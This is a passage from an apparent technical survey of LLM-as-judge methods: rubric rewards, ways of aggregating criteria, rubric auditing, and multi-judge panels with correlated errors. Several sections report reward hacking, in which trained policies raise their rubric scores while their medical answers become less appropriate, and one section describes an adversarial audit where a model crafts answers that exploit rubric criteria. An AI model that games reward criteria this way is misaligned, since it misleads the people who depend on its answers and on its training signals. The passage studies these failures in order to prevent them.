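Sun and colleagues came closer to a causal test by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for example by correcting an error, and checking whether the critique changed accordingly. Before training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After DeCert training, the figures were 88.9% and 11.1%. The trained judge's critiques evidently depend on what the answers contain, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't show that its verdicts depend on the critiques.

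A direct test would change the critique while keeping both answers the same. A researcher could replace the judge's main reason with its opposite, have the judge continue from there, and count how often the verdict changed. If the verdict rarely changed, better critiques would not be evidence of better verdicts, and a developer would have to check the verdicts separately.

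## Rubrics: splitting a judgement into criteria that can be checked

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge checks an answer against instead of deciding for itself what a good answer needs. This sets many of the judge's reasons in advance, whereas the methods in the previous section examine reasons after the judge has written them.

The baseline judge in Gunjal and colleagues' study only rates each answer from 1 to 10, so it can reward completeness in one answer and brevity in the next. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria must be put into words, organised, kept separate, and written so that each can be checked on its own. A request for a mark out of 10 meets none of these requirements. Some rubrics consist only of yes-or-no questions, while others use a grade for each dimension.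 Chen and colleagues mention a toolchain by Rao and Callison-Burch that supports both.

One medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria. The last column shows the weight the researchers gave each category.

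| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
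| Does not give the full amount without warning of the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

### Adding up the verdicts

For each criterion, the judge's verdict is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer earns its weight by avoiding it. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

Take a rubric with one criterion of each category, so that the weights add up to 2.9.

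| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails only the essential criterion | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66 |
| Falls only into the pitfall | 2.0 ÷ 2.9 = 0.69 |
| Fails only the important criterion | 2.2 ÷ 2.9 = 0.76 |
| Fails only the optional criterion | 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.90 |
| Meets only the essential criterion | 1.0 ÷ 2.9 = 0.34 |

Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that misses an essential fact is invalid. The weighted sum still gives it 0.66, nearly twice the reward of an answer that gets only the essential point right. This is compensation, where points from some criteria make up for failure on others. The penalty for missing an essential criterion is smaller in longer rubrics. The average medical rubric in the data has 7.5 criteria with a total weight of about 5.6, so the penalty is only 0.18.

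In the bicarbonate example, suppose an answer does the arithmetic, describes the patient correctly, warns about overcorrection and then recommends the full 780 mEq. It fails two criteria and scores 3.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.68. An answer that gives only "about 150 mEq over four hours" scores 1.9 ÷ 5.3 = 0.36. If these two answers form a group, GRPO gives the one with the dangerous dose an advantage of +1 and the one with the safe dose −1.

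The rubric also counts some things twice. An answer that writes out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 meets both the criterion about the formula and the one about the steps. It earns 1.7 for one line of arithmetic, which is more than the 1.0 for the right dose.

### Testing rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards in July 2025 with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared five rewards:

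- a plain rating from 1 to 10
- a rating from 1 to 10 that compares the answer with a reference answer
- four generic criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and helpful), with equal weights
- a rubric written for the prompt, with a program adding up the verdicts (explicit aggregation)
- the same rubric, with the judge reading all of it and giving one rating from 1 to 10 (implicit aggregation)

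Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, its scores were up to 31% higher than the plain rating's on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones, which the researchers attributed to the generic criteria missing what each question required.

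A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

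The rubric scores all come from implicit aggregation, so in the best result the judge combined the criteria itself, without a weighted sum. Much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what to look for.

Rubrics written without a reference answer barely beat ratings that used a reference answer but no rubric. Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. So the rubric format seems to help on its own, but roughly a third of the largest gain depends on the rubric writer having a good answer to work from.

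Small differences in these scores mean little, because what appears to be the same set-up, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second comparison, the score rose to 38.8% without the importance labels, stayed at 37.2% without the pitfalls, and fell to 34.9% with only the essential criteria. These results weakly suggest that having more criteria helps, but they give no evidence that the labels did.

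HealthBench also suits the method because it scores answers with rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could improve its score by learning what that judge wrongly accepts. The improvement on multiple-choice questions is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

### When easy criteria pay for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much compensation can matter in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted sum. Coverage, the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model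 wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two judges with no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

The researchers then changed the reward or the training one part at a time.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
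| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

An answer earns the combined weight of an all-or-nothing group only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group contains a reminder to drink water, which the policy includes 90% of the time, and a correct decision about urgency, which it makes 20% of the time. With a weighted sum in which each criterion has a weight of 0.5, raising either probability by 10 points adds 0.05 to the expected reward. With the all-or-nothing rule, if the two are independent, the expected reward starts at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Including the reminder 100% of the time raises it to 0.20, but making the correct decision 30% of the time raises it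 to 0.27, so the policy gains more from improving on the harder criterion.

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, has a model sort the criteria into two to five such groups and rewrite each group as one description. For a medical triage question, the groups are ruling out dangerous causes, deciding on tests, and deciding where the patient should go. Each description ends with a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

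Changing how the criteria combine, without rewording them, recovered between 8.9 and 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost, while changing the weights recovered none. Asking the judge for one overall score was the simplest fix and did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' results for implicit aggregation. But it leaves the developer with no separate verdicts to inspect when a reward looks wrong. It also worked less well on science questions, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

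No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Supervised training on example answers from the same data set reached 66.3, so the prompts and topics didn't cause the drop. On writing tasks, however, training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

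They also found a way to spot the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about as much. With all-or-nothing groups, naming an item did not raise the reward. The test takes a few thousand judge calls.

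#### Vetoes

A stricter remedy is to give no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The judge gives no, half or full credit on each criterion. The reward is 0 if an answer gets no credit on at least one essential criterion, or only half credit on two or more. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum.

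A veto stops an answer from making up for a failed essential criterion by scoring well on others, but it creates two other problems. The first is that all the answers in a group can tie, in which case the group produces no update. If one answer in ten meets the essential criteria, 43% of groups of eight tie because none of their answers do (0.9^8). Merging all the criteria into a single group had a similar effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where about two thirds of the policy's groups of answers then received identical rewards.

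Second, a veto magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets. With three essential criteria and independent errors, 14% of perfect answers get a reward of 0. In a weighted sum, each mistake lowers the reward only by that criterion's share.

A veto also depends on which criteria are labelled essential. The bicarbonate rubric labels both the formula and the dose essential, so the one-line answer with the safe dose gets 0, the same score as the answer with the dangerous dose.

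Before applying the veto, Yu and colleagues also stretch the scores on each criterion within a group of answers to make close scores easier to tell apart. This can make the veto harsher than it looks. If every answer scores well on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer that was 90% right on two essential criteria, but the worst in its group on each, would then count as only partly right on both and earn nothing.

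Their full method beat rewards based on the final answer alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. The method changed several things at once, so this comparison doesn't show what the veto contributed.

### Weights and double counting

Two criteria that measure nearly the same thing give that thing extra weight. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat the choice of weights as a statistical problem. Each criterion leans towards the better of two answers by some amount, its edge, but also makes errors. They prove an upper limit on the probability that the weighted sum picks the wrong answer. The limit falls as this ratio grows:

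(weighted sum of the edges)² ÷ variance of the weighted sum of the errors

Suppose three criteria each have an edge of 1 and an error variance of 1, and the errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.9. Equal weights give a ratio of 3² ÷ 4.8 = 1.88. The best weights are 0.53, 0.53 and 1, so the two overlapping criteria together count for little more than one, and the ratio rises to 2.05.

Finding the best weights requires labelled answers, because the edges must be known. Shen and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the correlations, from unlabelled answers. They transform the verdicts to remove the correlations, then weight the results equally. In the example, this gives the original criteria weights of 0.73, 0.73 and 1 and a ratio of 2.00, which achieves most of the possible gain. However, two verdicts can also agree because good answers tend to meet both criteria. This is hard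 to distinguish from duplication without labels, so the method may reduce the weight of two sound criteria.

Using these weights, GPT-4o as the judge picked the preferred answer in 73.7% of pairs on PPE, a set of about 10,000 human preferences. It did so in 71.2% of pairs with equal weights and 72.6% with weights that a language model chose.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing. They treat each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with the quality of the answer. They then estimate the quality that best explains the verdicts. A criterion that nearly every answer meets, whatever its quality, has little influence. Policies trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four test sets than policies trained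 with ordinary GRPO. In the standard form of this model, though, the estimate depends on the verdicts only through a weighted sum, with the discriminations as weights. The method is a principled way to choose those weights, but meeting easy criteria can still make up for failing hard ones.

### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it saw the reference answers. When six models wrote rubrics without them, the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score of the policy trained on its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

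Physicians' rubrics did no better than these, but Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 hard answer pairs in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' criteria focused on format and length and missed requirements that the prompts only implied, such as safety limits. The two results are compatible if the models don't know what a good answer contains, since a reference answer gives them that information.

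#### Splitting and filtering

Rubrics written from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In Shen and colleagues' tests, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench's answer pairs from 55.6% to 42.9%, which is below chance.

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers, and the model splits it into narrower ones. "Recommends a safe dose" might become one criterion about the amount and another about the time over which to give it.
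3. A filter discards any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that overlap with ones already on the list.
4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

| Rubric for the GPT-4o judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
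| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, correlation-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the gain on JudgeBench came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, before any splitting. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o wrote the answers being judged. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the full method reached only 62.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so a rubric based on Gemini's samples may work partly as an answer key, much as reference answers did for Gunjal and colleagues. The gain on PPE, where the labels are human preferences, is better evidence of what splitting and filtering contribute.

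The filter in step 3 relies on the stronger model being better in every respect. If that model writes longer answers, the filter will throw out a criterion that rewards brevity.

Shen and colleagues also report that the reward of a Qwen3-4B policy rose by up to 160% during training on their rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% on earlier rubrics. Each policy's reward came from the rubrics it was trained on, so the larger rise shows that the new rubrics left more room for improvement, but it doesn't measure quality. The policy also gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy on the difficult part of HealthBench, which is more informative.

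#### Compressing a pool of criteria

A developer may prefer one reusable rubric to a separate list for every prompt. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracts such a rubric from human preferences. A model reads 1,000 pairs of answers and lists 5 to 15 differences for each pair. A program groups similar criteria, and a model merges two of them only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. For one data set, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Of these, 40 each summarised at least ten of the originals, and the program picked 20 of the 40 that were common and different from one another.

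A difference between answers can be common without explaining why people prefer one of them. Many pairs differ in length, for example, but the longer answer may be preferred only half the time. The researchers therefore added a step that drops a criterion unless the preferred answer usually scores higher on it. This raised judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

#### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

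Chen and colleagues describe Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns. The judge learns to agree with preference labels while the writer stays fixed, and then the writer learns to produce criteria that help the fixed judge tell the two answers apart. Alternating gives steadier updates than training both at once. The labels record only which answer people preferred, so, as with the lucky verdicts in the previous section, a criterion that happens to favour the preferred answer earns credit even if it has nothing to do with why people preferred it.

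One safeguard is to test a rubric before training on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this for a policy that rewrites search queries. The rubric must rank good rewrites above baseline ones, in the order that experts prefer, and its scores must follow human labels on held-out pairs. Passing shows that the rubric works on answers like those in the test, but the policy's answers change during training, which is a reason to have experts repeat the check.

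### Missing, vague and compound criteria

Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent.

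They trained a medical policy on rubrics like these with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The three preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The same class of judge gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from the rubric and not from a judge too weak to apply it.

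Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to missing criteria but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum and supports this with experiments, but a different way of combining the criteria recovered less than two fifths of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria could account for some of the rest. In that paper's editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower an answer's score under the weighted sum, because no criterion forbade it. With ProRubric's failure clauses, it lowered the score by 5.8 points. In training, however, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so adding a few prohibitions isn't enough either.

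Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible measure of quality has no correlation with the list. The proof rules out a universal rubric but not a good rubric for a particular prompt, because it relies on a measure of quality chosen to suit the list as badly as possible.

Vague criteria cause a different failure. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that requires an answer to be helpful, factual and clear. With such a rubric, a judge may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. If a criterion required the judge to compare the answer with the policy, good prose alone would be less likely to earn a high score.

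Compound criteria are easy to misjudge. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and three stronger judges all disagreed. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Splitting such criteria makes them easier to check but can reward incomplete answers. If "Gives the dose and the period over which to give it" becomes two criteria in a weighted sum, the policy can get half the credit for a dose with no period. To avoid this, the judge could give a separate verdict on each part, and a program could award credit only if both parts are met.

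Some kinds of quality may not divide into criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the known order of quality, while pairwise comparisons reached 0.908.

### Auditing a rubric

Roy and colleagues audit a reusable rubric by checking whether its criteria are well formed, whether judges who use it agree, whether it helps them predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can score well. For the last check, they give one model a criterion and have it write an answer meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. A third model, which isn't shown the score or the attack, decides whether the answer really is an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that the third model confirms as exploits.

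The researchers compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. These included Inverse CAI, which condenses preferences into a few principles, Auto-Rubric, which derives 20 criteria from preference pairs, and AgentEval, which works from a description of the task. The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha values.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on human preferences | Fool rate |
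|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, repaired for preferences | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, repaired against exploits | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Judges using Inverse CAI's principles agreed well, but exploits fooled them more than half the time, so agreement does not guarantee robustness. Judges using Auto-Rubric were fooled least often of these, but they also agreed least, and its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

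To make a criterion harder to exploit, a model reviews answers that wrongly scored well and proposes changes from a fixed set. The model can state when the criterion applies, name things that deserve no credit, cap the score if a key condition fails, or specify that strengths can't make up for a particular fault. The researchers accept a revision only if it lowers the fool rate on development data without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set limit. This cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Without the limit on agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.488.

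The absolute figures are less certain than the improvement. Three people checked the third model's decisions, and a majority of them confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits it had flagged. If the share of false alarms was the same before and after the repair, the true rates were nearer 34% and 26%. Roy and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the repaired rubrics. Unlike the attacking model, a policy in training doesn't see the criteria, but it can try many thousands of answers, and training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

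In Yu and colleagues' method, a program helps check criteria that concern a number, a time or a position in an image. The judge only copies the relevant value out of the answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The judge doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never states it. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data could be checked this way.

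They tested these precautions with 1,000 answers designed to deserve no credit. The table shows how often the judge gave them credit and its accuracy on ordinary answers.

| Set-up | Ordinary answers: accuracy | No final answer: false credit | Deliberate attacks: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

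On ordinary answers, the judge was slightly more accurate without the program, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to keep it.

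## Combining several judges

When a judge is unreliable, a developer can collect more verdicts and combine them. The developer can ask the same judge again, ask different judges, or learn how much weight to give each judge's score.

Suppose a judge's score equals the answer's true quality plus three independent errors. All judges share one of them, such as a liking for long answers. Another belongs to one judge, such as a taste for bullet points. The last is random and changes with every call. Call their variances (average squared sizes) S, J and R. If a program averages m calls to each of k judges, the variance of the remaining error is

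S + J ÷ k + R ÷ (k × m)

With S at 0.4 and J and R at 0.3 each, the results are as follows.

| Scores averaged | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|
| One call to one judge | 1.00 |
| Nine calls to one judge | 0.73 |
| One call to each of nine judges | 0.47 |
| Unlimited calls to unlimited judges | 0.40 |

Calling one judge repeatedly removes only the random error. A panel also removes errors specific to individual judges, so nine judges do better than nine calls to one judge. Neither method reduces the error that all the judges share. Learned weights can sometimes reduce it, if the judges have that error to different degrees.

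### Asking one judge again

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) measured the benefit of repeated sampling with DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model that writes principles for judging an answer before it writes the critique. Voting over 32 samples raised its overall benchmark score from 69.9 to 71.0. Most of the gain came on RewardBench, where the score rose from 86.0 to 88.5. Voting added 0.6 points on each of the two PPE tests. The overall gain is small for 31 extra calls, which suggests that most of this judge's mistakes recur from one sample to the next.

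The researchers also trained a scalar model to rate whether each sample's principles and critique were correct, and counted only the votes from the higher-rated half. Unlike plain voting, this can remove samples with bad reasoning, provided the scalar model does not make the same mistakes as the judge.

Using extra calls for separate steps may work better than repeating the whole judgement. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared two judges for agents that operate software through a graphical interface. One voted over repeated calls, and the other made its assessment in three stages. After experts checked both judges' verdicts, the researchers chose the three-stage design for their reward model. They credit its advantage to the structured steps, which make a long sequence of screenshots and text less ambiguous.

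### The jury argument

The mathematical case for asking different judges dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. For a choice between two verdicts, it has two premises:

1. Each judge is right more often than wrong.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If both conditions hold, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges and 90.1% with nine, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join.

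The first premise has to hold for the kind of answer being judged, not just on average across all answers. If a certain style of wrong answer fools each judge 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges will be right about such answers only 9.9% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge. Finding these answers is also what would most increase a policy's reward during training.

The second premise can be tested by measuring how strongly the judges' errors correlate. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. When k votes each have variance V and a mean correlation of ρ, their average has variance V × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k. The average of n independent votes has variance V ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

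effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391 give 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, five judges give 1.95 and a hundred give 2.52. If any added judges are as correlated as the first nine, no panel can exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

### Nine judges tested

Kohli (2026) measured that correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the MNLI and SNLI data sets, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three data sets, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. A fourth test used answer pairs from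 RewardBench. Each test had 1,000 items.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
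| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Kohli made the prediction by simulating each judge's votes separately, using that judge's error rates on items of similar difficulty. The real panel fell short of the prediction by 6.8 to 22.0 percentage points. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

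More elaborate ways of counting the votes closed little of this gap. Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates without correct labels. It estimates the labels from the votes, measures how often each judge disagrees with those estimates, and uses the error rates to revise them, repeating until the estimates stop changing. It closed at most 10.5% of the gap, on AlphaNLI, and did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. It rates judges that make the same mistake as reliable because they agree with one another. Weighting judges by measured accuracy requires correct labels, and it added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere.

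The comparison with the best single judge slightly understates the benefit of a panel, since Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge. A developer without labels might have chosen any of the nine. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. But a few hundred labelled examples would often be enough to pick one of the better judges, which costs a ninth as much to run as the panel.

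Some of the correlation comes from the items rather than the models. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random from those collected, and they amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The draws were independent, but they tended to miss the majority answer on the same ambiguous items. The formula does not distinguish correlation caused by items that are hard for everyone from correlation caused by a bias the judges learned in training.

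Written reasoning did not make the judges more independent. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step on MNLI, the mean correlation rose to 0.456, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature hardly changed the correlation.

### Different families, different kinds of judge

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce correlation in Kohli's panel. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had, because the strongest models tend to fail on the same hard items.

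*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with small models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before they answer. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All five models checked answers against the same rubrics, on material that people had also graded.

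For Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct level. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

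Some of those errors may not be real errors, because where several people had graded the material, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. Shared training data could account for others, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 labelled some of the Decider's training examples. On one set of learner essays, however, the Decider matched the human grade on 47% to 51% of criteria, while the three language models matched it on 14% to 30%. A judge can evidently make different errors from the language models, though the researchers can't explain why the Decider does.

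Small judges show the same pattern. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters could check answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against a reference. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The paper also tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, which is well within sampling error of Phi-4's score, and the worst was right 88.82% of the time.

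Letting the judges discuss the answer made their verdicts less accurate. Three judges gave verdicts and then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.04% of the time, against 87.81% for one copy working alone. Debates between different models reached at most 84.52%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade another to abandon a correct verdict. Discussion also removes whatever independence the judges had at the start, so a developer who wants a useful vote should collect the verdicts separately.

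### Effective size depends on what is being estimated

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the exercise with 32 newer models from ten developers. On the same kind of MNLI items, the 32 judges gave 1.97 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges did. That implies a mean correlation of about 0.49. The panels had different members, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the prediction that adding judges soon stops helping.

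The paper's main point is that a panel's effective size depends on what the panel is used to estimate. Suppose 60% of people would give an item label A, 30% B and 10% C, and that all 32 judges answer A. The panel correctly identifies the most common label but estimates the split poorly, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. A single randomly chosen person's label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and averaging the labels of n such people divides that error by n. For estimating the split, the 32 judges are therefore about as accurate as 0.54 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2 people.

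Li and colleagues calculated this second size for their real panels, along with a third that measures how varied the judges' errors are.

| Measure for 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes on the most common label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human labels needed to estimate the split equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human labels with equally varied errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

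The last row is the largest because it doesn't account for the size of the errors or whether they cancel out. Two judges can be wrong in quite different ways and still have an average far from the human split, so a high diversity score doesn't by itself show that a panel is accurate. Which row matters for training depends on the reward. A preference pair needs only the winner, but a reward meant to reflect the share of people who would like an answer needs the split.

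They also looked for better panels of five and seven judges. In all eight cases they tested, replacing at most two members of the panel made up of the most accurate models gave both higher accuracy and more varied errors. When they chose the swap for variety, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. When they chose it for accuracy, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The swaps made for variety helped by removing strong judges that duplicated each other. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

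This may explain part of the disappointing result in *SLMJURY*, where every jury came from the five best judges. But Li and colleagues tried thousands of possible swaps and used the same 1,000 items both to choose between them and to score them, so luck probably accounts for some of the improvement. A developer would need fresh labelled items to find out how much.

### What a panel does well

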